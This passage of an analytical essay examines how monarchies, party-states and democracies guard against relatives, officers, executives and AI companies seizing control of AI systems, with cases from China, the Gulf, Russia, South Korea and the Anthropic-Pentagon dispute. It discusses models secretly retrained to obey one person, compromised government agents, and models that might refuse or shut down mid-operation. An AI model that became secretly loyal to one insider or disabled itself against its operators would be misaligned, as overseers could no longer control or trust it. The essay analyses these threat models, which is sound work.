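These measures make open defiance by a Chinese AI company very unlikely, but they would be less useful against a hidden seizure. A party cell can report what employees are talking about, a state director can object to a sale, and a security assessment can reveal that a chatbot answers political questions in forbidden ways. The party can't learn from any of these whose commands a model obeys. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company or research institute uses internally and doesn't offer to the public, and an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would probably start with one of those.

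A company acting alone would still be weak, since the police could arrest its managers and the state could cut off its electricity. The party should worry more about a company that works with a faction. The company might be secretly helping the official who is supposed to supervise it, and he would then send Beijing reassuring reports.

State control of companies can also strengthen one leader's personal power. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) sees a clear push under Xi to centralise control over the AI sector. One of Xi's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and the state has promoted AI firms that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that the people who grow rich and influential this way could become an alternative base of support for the leader, which would give him more freedom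 in dealing with the established elite. He adds that nobody yet knows how far this will go.

If he is right, the measures that stop a company from seizing AI could also make it harder for the leader's allies to replace him. A general or provincial party secretary might approve of Beijing's control over DeepSeek but object if, in practice, Xi personally held that control.

### Zero Trust

The best-documented case of Chinese insiders resisting an AI system involves Zero Trust, an anti-corruption program that their superiors used to monitor them. It could cross-check more than 150 government databases. It looked for suspicious patterns in property transfers, land purchases, construction and house demolitions, according to a summary on Dailymotion of reporting by the South China Morning Post. It also searched for unusual rises in savings, new cars and bids for government contracts in the names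 of officials, their relatives or their friends. It then estimated the likelihood that an official was corrupt and determined whether to alert the authorities.

In the original newspaper report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, Chen wrote that the program had caught 8,721 officials in only 30 counties and cities, or about 290 in each. China has roughly 2,800 county-level districts, so the same rate nationwide would have meant some 800,000 cases. The 30 places may not have been typical, but it's easy to see why officials elsewhere would not have wanted the program to spread.

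Zero Trust didn't spread. Gunitsky writes that local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, and that it had probably worked too well. The evidence about motives is thinner than the numbers, and most of what outsiders know about the system seems to come from Chen's one report. MobyGeek's *Chinese Officials Are Shutting Down AI For Corrupt Detection* relays a milder explanation from a researcher on the project, that local officials didn't feel comfortable with the new technology. Officials may also have had legitimate reasons to distrust accusations based on a machine's probabilities.

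Xi could remove his most senior general, but the national leadership did not keep a computer program running in a few dozen counties against the wishes of local officials. Thousands of local officials are much harder to replace at once than one general, though replacing a general also has drawbacks. Beijing needs the officials to collect taxes, run schools and carry out its policies, and they can get their way without rebelling. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that although Xi controls the political centre, he remains frustrated with local officials, who often feign compliance or stay passive. In January 2026 Xi complained of "two-faced" officials who profess support for the leadership's orders and then ignore them.

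Tougher discipline doesn't necessarily solve this. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials who face punishment both for mistakes and for inaction learn to document everything and report the numbers their superiors want. If Beijing ordered an audit of who controls local AI systems, officials could easily report satisfactory results even if they were inaccurate.

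The party still uses AI to watch its members. In January 2025, its discipline commission called for using big data to fight corruption, and guidelines on AI checks of public tenders followed, according to NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding*. The same month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who administered state-owned assets, after an AI system flagged several tenders. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the people reviewing their bids. State media, such as CGTN (2026), also praise AI for tracking villages' collective property and poverty relief money. These targets are all fairly low-level, and the published cases don't include an AI system that checks the Politburo, the military commission or the staff who run the AI.

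Officials who resist this kind of surveillance may be protecting their bribes, but they are also denying the top leadership a file on every subordinate, which would be very useful to a leader who wanted to remove rivals. Their resistance to Zero Trust is thus some evidence that people inside a party-state see AI as a threat to their own position. They feared AI working as intended in the hands of their superiors, and a ban on insider seizure would not protect them from that. They would need a limit on what the party's leaders may do with AI. Their power to obstruct such a system will shrink if Beijing can eventually govern the counties without them.

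## How monarchies and personal rulers guard against relatives, commanders and suppliers

A king puts relatives in charge of his army because he has no party committees or commissars to watch it. They would lose their wealth, and perhaps their lives, if the dynasty fell. But a brother or cousin is also one of the few people who could take the throne and hope to keep it, because he belongs to the family that is supposed to rule. For decades, Saudi kings dealt with this danger by never letting one relative command all the soldiers.

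### Dividing the soldiers

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for measures that make a coup harder, such as rival forces, rotated commanders and promotion for loyalty. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves in a region where plotters attempted 55 coups between 1949 and 1980 and succeeded in half of them. All three regimes filled the posts that plotters would need to control with people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion. They built a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies, which watched the army and each other and reported separately to the ruler. They also encouraged professional skill among regular officers, and they spent heavily on all these measures.

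A ruling family can be too small to staff a state's security forces by itself. Quinlivan estimates that the al-Saud family makes up about 2 in every 1,000 people in Saudi Arabia. Roughly one Saudi in seven was a man aged 20 to 39, so even if every such man in the family had joined the security forces, they would have supplied only 0.3 per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000, and the conflict in Northern Ireland required as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000. The family therefore has to trust outsiders with weapons. The al-Saud could match the American ratio by themselves if machines let each of these men do the work of seven, and the Northern Irish ratio if each could do the work of seventy. Nothing like that exists yet, but a small dynasty would gain more from automated policing than a large party would.

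The Saudi kings recruited their National Guard from tribes that had stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929. By the late 1990s the Guard had eight brigades to the regular army's nine. In the 1970s the government sent the army to new bases near the borders and stationed Guard units between those bases and the capital. Quinlivan argues that a second army of this kind has to be strong enough and close enough to fight disloyal troops before they reach the palace, but doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It should also report to the ruler directly, not through the defence ministry.

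The family also divided these forces among its branches. From the early 1960s, Ibn Saud's son Sultan ran the defence ministry and another son, Abdullah, ran the National Guard. A third, Nayef, took over the interior ministry and its police in 1975. Each kept his post for more than three decades, and Abdullah eventually passed the Guard to his son Mutaib. A prince who used his troops to attempt a coup would have faced two other forces under relatives who had no wish to serve him.

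Coup-proofing may protect rulers less than their long reigns suggest. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated measures prevent coups in quick succession and give a ruler more time, but leave him at high risk of being overthrown in one. Officers who haven't rebelled for thirty years may still intend to when they get a chance.

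### Saudi Arabia in 2017

King Salman ended the division among the branches in 2017. His son Mohammed bin Salman was already defence minister. In June the king made him crown prince in place of an older cousin, Mohammed bin Nayef, who also lost the interior ministry. State media announced that 31 of the 34 members of the Allegiance Council, a body of senior princes, had approved the change. In July a royal decree moved domestic intelligence and the counter-terrorism forces from the interior ministry to a new agency reporting to the king. On 4 November the king dismissed Mutaib from the National Guard, and the authorities detained him and other princes, ministers and businessmen on allegations of corruption, holding many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. Mutaib went free later that month after agreeing to a settlement that an official put at more than $1 billion.

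Within five months, no relative with a power base of his own commanded a large armed force. This was thorough protection against a coup, because the king had removed both of the men best placed to lead one. But those men were also best placed to stop the crown prince if he overreached. The removals don't show whether he feared a coup by his cousins or wanted to rule without them, because he would have taken the same steps in the same order either way.

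Saudi kings appoint and dismiss ministers by decree, so the king did not need to break a rule. Chin and Wright count only illegal seizures as self-coups, so they would probably exclude this case. If three branches of a family each ran their own AI system, a king could just as lawfully merge the systems under his son, and a ban on insider seizure would not stop him.

### Who runs AI in the Gulf

No Gulf government is known to have publicly discussed the danger of a ruler's relative or an officer taking over its AI systems, so the rulers' views have to be inferred from the people they put in charge.

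Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, which launched the AI company HUMAIN in May 2025. He also chairs HUMAIN, according to Arab News' *Saudi crown prince launches HUMAIN to position Kingdom as global AI hub*. In November 2026 the state oil company, Aramco, completed its purchase of 49 percent of HUMAIN, leaving the fund with 51 percent. Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that HUMAIN plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. The second shareholder does little to check the first, because the state also owns most of Aramco and no other branch of the royal family gained a seat of its own through the sale. Control of Saudi AI is therefore concentrated in the crown prince's hands, as control of the army has been since 2017.

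The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family. Mohamed bin Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, is the federation's president. His relatives hold most of the important AI posts.

| Body | What it does | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Sets AI policy and investment priorities for Abu Dhabi | Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother; the crown prince is his deputy |
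| G42 | Builds AI systems and data centres | Tahnoon |
| MGX | Invests in technology | Tahnoon |
| L'IMAD | Invests for the state, including in technology | Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's son and Abu Dhabi's crown prince |
| Federal AI agent programme | Automates federal ministries and services | Mansour bin Zayed, another brother, oversees it |

Tahnoon has by far the strongest position. He is also the country's National Security Adviser, as The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) notes, so he advises the president on threats, sets AI policy in the richest emirate and chairs its leading AI company, G42. The council he leads is Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس الذكاء الاصطناعي والتكنولوجيا المتقدمة* (2026). At least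 four people, including Tahnoon and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sit on both that council and G42's board, so the council would be poorly placed to handle complaints if G42 misused its systems.

The president can still take assets away from his brother. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi folded ADQ, a $263 billion fund that Tahnoon had chaired, into the crown prince's L'IMAD. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) gives no political motive, and Tahnoon kept several other posts, including the chair of a $1 trillion fund. The transfer may have been meant to build up the heir, to weaken a brother who had become too powerful, or only to reorganise the emirate's investments. Tahnoon lost ADQ's airline, nuclear power plants and stock exchange, but he kept control of G42.

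So the family has divided the offices but done little to divide control of the technology. The president, Tahnoon and Mansour are full brothers, and the crown prince is the president's son, so the offices are divided only within one branch of a much larger family. The old Saudi arrangement worked because a second armed force answered to a different prince through a separate chain of command. For AI, the equivalent would be a second system, about as capable as the first, run by a relative who didn't need permission from whoever ran the first. Abu Dhabi does have another developer of AI models, a state research institute that makes the Falcon series, but Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the agency that oversees the institute, is a member of Tahnoon's council.

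The president may be comfortable with his brother's control of G42, either because he trusts him or because his brother depends on his favour and so can't use G42 against him. But this trust is personal and may not survive the president's death. His son would then inherit a state whose best AI systems his uncle had spent years assembling.

### Automating the ministries

The Emirates is using AI in government as well as for research and investment, which raises the stakes. In April 2026 Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes agents that would carry out tasks and make decisions on their own. Abu Dhabi has a separate plan to run its government entirely on AI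 by 2027, and in September its crown prince chaired the first meeting of the emirate's Executive Council to use a platform of AI agents, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

The federal programme has started with agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects*. None of this work involves armed force, and "half" is a count of services, which doesn't show how much power the agents will have. But a person who secretly controlled the tax agent could order audits of a rival's companies and spare his own, and one who controlled the procurement agent could send contracts to his friends. Officials in many countries do such things by hand, but they need colleagues who keep quiet, whereas with a compromised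 agent a few technicians might be enough.

The plan also gives ministers a reason not to investigate who can redirect the agents. Over the two years, the government will judge them on their ability to adopt the new systems and how fast they do it. A minister who delays a deployment for six months to find out who can change the agent's instructions will look slow beside one who doesn't ask. The announcement promises rules on data sharing, security and continuous performance assessment, but it doesn't mention any check on who can redirect the agents. Such checks may exist in unpublished documents.

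### Guards from abroad

Rulers who distrust their own people have often hired foreigners. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest coup-proofing device. Byzantine emperors kept the Varangian Guard, recruited largely from Scandinavia and later England. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, now the UAE's president, paid a company owned by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. Foreign soldiers have no relatives in the officer corps and can't plausibly claim the throne. If their employer falls, they may lose their jobs and have to leave the country.

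Foreign AI companies could play a similar part. Gunitsky and Schneier see AI engineers as a new palace guard. Most autocracies can't build frontier AI themselves, so Gunitsky expects many of these engineers to be foreigners. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the Emirates' flagship AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi.

Suppose a prince who runs the national AI company wants the government's AI agents to obey him alone. If the model runs on his own machines, a few of his engineers can secretly retrain it. If an American company runs it, he needs help from people who have no stake in the succession and whose families his police can't reach. The company may also keep records of his requests on foreign servers, where he can't delete them. Relying on a foreign company therefore helps protect the rest of the ruling family, without requiring any agreement among the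 princes.

This safeguard depends on the contract, however. A supplier will normally obey its customer, so if the customer is the prince's own company, he can cut off his relatives by closing their accounts, without asking anyone to tamper with the model. To protect the family against him, the contract would have to give several branches of the family accounts that he couldn't close, and require the supplier to tell all of them about any change to the model's instructions. No contract in the Gulf is publicly known to include such terms.

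A foreign supplier also answers to a foreign government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington, 1:21 the next morning in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

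The dispute was about hacking. Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department tried to keep the models from foreign military intelligence services, especially in countries such as China and Russia, but its order covered every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls that scope unprecedented. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, but it now treated access to a model as one. A customer sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

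On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, and Anthropic confirmed that it could supply the model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

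The order is the best evidence so far of how suddenly a ruler could lose a system he rents, though it did not concern the Gulf or coups and did not affect OpenAI's models. Losing a chatbot for two weeks is a nuisance, but if half of a government's services ran on the missing model, ministers might struggle to pay suppliers or audit taxes. A ruler would suffer more from this than a plotter, because the ruler has a government to run. A plotter who knew a cut-off was coming could even time his coup to match it.

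The exemption of 26 June may worry a ruling family more than the original order, because it showed that Washington can restore access to chosen users while everyone else waits. In a succession dispute, an American official could license the prince he preferred and deny access to his rivals. There is no sign that anyone in Washington has considered this, and it would do serious diplomatic damage. The Varangians could also cause trouble for the emperor they guarded, but they were not under the daily legal authority of another great power, as an American AI supplier is.

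Rulers can reduce this dependence by using open models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 G42 joined an alliance for open and secure AI that the chipmaker Nvidia had started. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, quotes Peng Xiao calling frontier open models "essential". In October Tahnoon's council discussed support for open models. Abu Dhabi had been releasing open models for years before the June order, so the timing of these steps doesn't show that the order had alarmed its leaders.

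The Commerce Department could not cut off an open model running on G42's machines by sending a letter. But there would be no foreign engineers to refuse an improper request and no records abroad, and the people best able to alter the model would work for Tahnoon. Abu Dhabi's ruler can therefore lower his exposure to Washington only by raising his exposure to his brother, unless he also gives someone else in the family the means to inspect the system. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists one possible outside witness on the board, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which owns a minority stake in G42. A director who attends a few meetings a year might notice a strange contract but is unlikely to detect changes to the model.

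### Russia and the Wagner mutiny

Russia under Vladimir Putin is an example of personal rule, in which one leader's decisions outweigh those of party, army or family. Putin has relied on security services that compete for his favour, and for some years also on Wagner, a private military company led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Putin later said the state had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023.

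In June 2023 the defence ministry told Wagner's men to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On 24 June his fighters took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance, and a column set off for Moscow. It shot down several military aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the capital. Prigozhin turned back that evening after Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered a deal. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

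Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, not Putin, so many scholars would call this a mutiny instead of a coup attempt. It still tested Putin's protection. No major army unit joined Wagner, but few tried to stop it. That fits Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers wait to see what other soldiers will do. If Prigozhin had kept going and a few garrisons had declared for him, the same caution might have helped him.

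Russia did have a second army of the kind Quinlivan describes. Putin created the National Guard in 2016 and put his former bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov, in charge. But Quinlivan argues that such a force needs the same equipment as the regular army, or nobody will take it into account, and Zolotov's men had no tanks. Within days of the mutiny, Zolotov announced that they would get heavy weapons. He also claimed that his service had known from leaks roughly when Prigozhin would move. The column drove on for most of a day while people all over the world watched videos of it, so if Zolotov's claim is true, the failure was not one of intelligence. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues more generally that AI helps autocrats see but leaves them dependent on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey.

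Better surveillance alone would therefore have helped Putin little on 24 June. Armed drones that fired on the column without waiting to see which side was winning would have helped much more, though he would then have had to worry about whoever controlled them. Prigozhin himself was a contractor who depended on the state for money and weapons, and the attempt to take away his independence provoked Wagner's mutiny. A ruler who let a private company run his AI systems for years and then tried to bring it under a ministry would be taking a similar risk.

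The Kremlin already treats technical workers as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. When Putin ordered a mobilisation in September, the government gave IT workers waivers. Gunitsky reads this as a sign that the state depends on them. An AI system may need only a few engineers, but the state can't know in advance which ones or train replacements quickly, so it has to keep them all.

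The waivers are weaker evidence that the Kremlin feared insiders. Workers in banking, telecommunications and the state media received them too, and a government at war would want to keep its payment systems running whether or not it worried about coups. The waivers do show that when the Kremlin needed people it couldn't easily replace, it chose to offer them benefits instead of threatening them. Such benefits may keep engineers in the country, but they may not keep them loyal, since Prigozhin mutinied even though the Kremlin had paid him well.

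## How democracies guard against executives, officers and companies

American military officers swear an oath to the Constitution that doesn't mention the president. An officer loyal to the Constitution can serve rival politicians in turn and refuse to obey any who break the law, whereas loyalty bought with money, like Prigozhin's, may last only until someone threatens the arrangement. Democracies also try to ensure that anyone seizing power would need help from people he can't easily replace.

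Democracies divide command of their soldiers and police. The US president commands the federal armed forces, but state governors normally command the National Guard in their own states, and most police answer to cities and counties. Legislatures control spending. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and England's Bill of Rights of 1689 outlawed a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Courts can strike down a leader's orders, and voters can remove the leader from office. But judges and election officials have no troops, so their decisions take effect only if soldiers and civil servants carry them out. Many democracies therefore allow or require officials to refuse unlawful orders. German soldiers, for example, must not obey orders that would make them commit a crime.

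Civil servants can block a leader by carrying on as before. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) points out that a new president's sweeping orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. The essay warns that replacing them with AI agents would be new, and more complicated than using AI to assess storm damage or spot fraudulent bills.

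Legislatures' control of spending may also weaken as a safeguard. It works before a coup, when legislators can refuse to fund a force that could carry one out, but it has never been much use against a quick coup already under way. Legislators can see the danger in a request for 50,000 presidential guards, but they may not be able to tell from a contract for military software whose orders the software will obey.

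### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all legislators, 151 of 300, demand it. Yoon's decree banned the National Assembly from meeting, but to prevent a vote he had to enforce the ban before 151 legislators reached the chamber.

The special forces' helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused at 22:46 and twice more because nobody would clearly explain what the flights were for, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, an article on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The helicopters didn't reach the Assembly until 23:40. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, had orders to bring the legislators out of the building, but he told his troops to stop and wait before the bridge to the island where the Assembly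 stands.

Another unit did storm the building. Its commander, Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, later said his orders were to keep legislators out of the chamber so they couldn't vote, according to Interaksyon's *South Korea special forces officer says he had orders to block lawmakers* (2024). His superior, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and pull people out because there weren't yet enough legislators for a vote. A lawyer for Yoon denied that the president had used such words, The Korea Times (2024) reports. Investigators put the order between 00:40 and 00:50, according to the encyclopedia article *Kwak Jong-geun*. The 190 legislators present voted unanimously at 01:02, and the motion would have failed if the soldiers had removed 40 of them.

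Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwak said he held his men back because dragging out legislators was clearly illegal. But according to The Asia Business Daily, he had learned two days earlier of his mission to secure the Assembly and five other sites, and on the night he sent the troops. The Korea Times' *Army's special warfare chief arrested in martial law probe* (2024) reports that a military court later issued a warrant for his arrest over his allegedly "integral" part in an insurrection. He also described his refusal only after the plan had failed, when he had good reason to stress it. The evidence for Kim Moon-sang's refusals is stronger, because the helicopters were in fact late.

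Yoon lifted martial law at about 04:30. The Assembly's first attempt to impeach him failed when most of his party stayed away, but the second succeeded on 14 December with 204 votes. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously in April 2025, and he later received a life sentence for insurrection. The courts and legislature therefore acted mostly after the danger had passed. In the two and a half hours between the declaration and the Assembly's vote against martial law, Yoon's opponents depended heavily on a few officers who were slow to follow orders, suspicious of them or unwilling to obey.

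### If the orders had gone to machines

An automated airspace desk might have cleared the helicopters in seconds if the request carried a valid military code. Driverless vehicles would not have stopped before the bridge unless someone had programmed them to check whether the order was valid. Machines that obeyed only the president would have entered the chamber.

Legislators could still have voted, but they would have had to get past the machines to do so. The vote might also have had less effect. Yoon gave way about three and a half hours after it, and to hold out longer he would have needed soldiers willing to defy the Assembly as well as the law. With machines that kept operating despite the vote, he could have held out without such soldiers.

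Kwak also didn't tell the president that he had stopped the operation, according to The Asia Business Daily. If Yoon had known at once, he might have had time to call another commander. Automation could remove this delay, because an officer couldn't hide his disobedience if a machine transmitted its position and status every second.

Machines could also be better than soldiers at refusing. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law, and a system trained that way would have no career or pension to lose. The order to drag out legislators is a fairly easy case. The airspace request is harder, because a South Korean president may lawfully declare martial law in some circumstances, and at 22:46 the colonel knew only that the flights had no clear purpose. He refused because something seemed wrong, whereas a system built to wait for proof of illegality would probably have let the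 helicopters through.

The officers also made separate decisions. Suppose an operation needs three officers to obey, and each has an even chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the operation succeeds one time in eight. If copies of one AI model fill all three posts and judge the order in the same way, it succeeds half the time. If somebody has secretly altered the model to obey, it succeeds every time. Reliably training the model to refuse such orders could instead bring the chance close to zero, so automating an army doesn't necessarily make a self-coup easier. But it makes the outcome depend on whoever trains the model and can change its instructions. In Seoul, the defence ministry would have been responsible for this, and the minister was one of the plotters.

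### Watching the people who say no

A leader who still relies on human officials can also use AI to find the disobedient ones. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. An official who delays a file, for example, can plausibly say he was busy. Governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine previously separate records, so a leader can identify and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from both democracies and authoritarian regimes, and wants new legal protection for officials' independence.

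Systems that predict disloyalty may not be very accurate. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a dilemma for any ruler who uses one. If he sets a low threshold for suspicion, he punishes many loyal people and provokes a backlash, but if he sets a high one, he misses real threats. Suppose 100 of 10,000 officials would refuse an unlawful order. A system that flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else produces 585 names, 495 of them loyal officials. A stricter system might flag only half a percent of the loyal officials but miss half of those who would refuse.

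This is a serious problem for a ruler who wants to keep his good officials. It matters less to one who mainly wants obedience, because the 9,415 people not on the list will have learned that delay is dangerous. Chinese local officials got rid of Zero Trust partly because Beijing couldn't replace them all. Officials in a democracy can also often challenge a dismissal in court, but a lawsuit may take years, and plotters need them out of the way for only a night.

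Officials who quietly obstruct an elected government may be protecting democracy, but they may also be protecting their own budgets or defeating a policy that voters chose. A government therefore has legitimate reasons to monitor its staff, and a ban on such monitoring would be hard to defend. Nagawa's proposal to update the legal protections is more realistic, though someone will also need to enforce them.

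### A company ahead of the state

The guards described so far apply to people who work for the state. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers a company that isn't bound by them. She observes that the leading AI developers have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability.

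Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every year. A three-month lead then makes a company's systems about 19 percent more capable than its rival's. If research runs ten times as fast, the same lead equals 30 months of ordinary progress and makes them nearly six times as capable. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with such a lead would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. Human institutions and other companies' AI might then be unable to defend against it, so the police and the army would have to rely on the company's own AI to protect them from it. If that AI obeyed the chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company might instead sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

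Cotra's argument depends on the speed of that feedback loop, which nobody knows. Weapons also take time to build and test, and Steckler's objections about hardware apply to a company with no army at least as much as to a general. The state could send police to the company's offices before any of this happened. One reader replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and that a president could then shape the models' values and release dates. That would end the danger from the chief executive but create narrow control under the president.

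A company might not reveal how far ahead it was. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study internal deployment, in which a developer uses an AI system that nobody outside the company can use. They argue that the most advanced systems will appear first inside companies, possibly with fewer safeguards, and that some may never be released. A company that can automate its researchers' work gains an advantage each time it does so, and may not want to sell that advantage to competitors. One of the two dangers they examine is that a company could accumulate enough power, undetected, to disrupt democratic institutions.

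Stix and colleagues recommend restricting which employees can use a company's internal AI system, setting up an oversight board, and telling government agencies what the system can do. They reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal use, though the wording doesn't always make this clear. But their recommendations are addressed to the companies. A board appointed by a chief executive is unlikely to stop him from misusing a model, so sharing information with government agencies is probably the most useful of these measures against a seizure of power by a company's leaders.

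Cotra would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has exclusive access. But some models may be too dangerous to sell. Her other proposal, which could also cover those models, is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training. Both proposals need an outsider to check compliance, and for the second, the outsider must be able to detect whether a model is secretly loyal to someone.

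### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought in public over who should set limits on military AI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

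On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

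The Department's case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. He objected to what he described as the company's demand for a role in approving operations. He later said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them to request an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the ban that the company did not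 object to that use.

The dispute can be read as a warning about unelected executives. A few people at a private company train a system that soldiers depend on, and nobody outside can fully see how it works. If those people can decide what the army may do with it, they hold power that no voter gave them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Department on roughly these grounds, arguing that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. On this account, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, since the Department denied wanting either of the two prohibited uses. WFMD, an American radio station, reported its spokesman as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Department didn't want AI weapons without human involvement.

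It can equally be read as a warning about the executive branch. Surveillance of a whole population and weapons that need no soldiers are two of the tools that would most help a president act without the cooperation of reluctant officials. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the president's own lawyers decide what is lawful and nobody else sees the requests. Amodei had written in January that democracies needed firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but in the negotiations he mostly made the narrower arguments that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do.

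The courts reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Department's systems, or see what users asked it. The restrictions existed only in the contract. The law at issue covered sabotage and similar acts by an "adversary".

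On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The law behind this designation covered manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that no bad motive was needed. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but reasoned that the Department would always need newer models and that Anthropic would shape each one through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a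 spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

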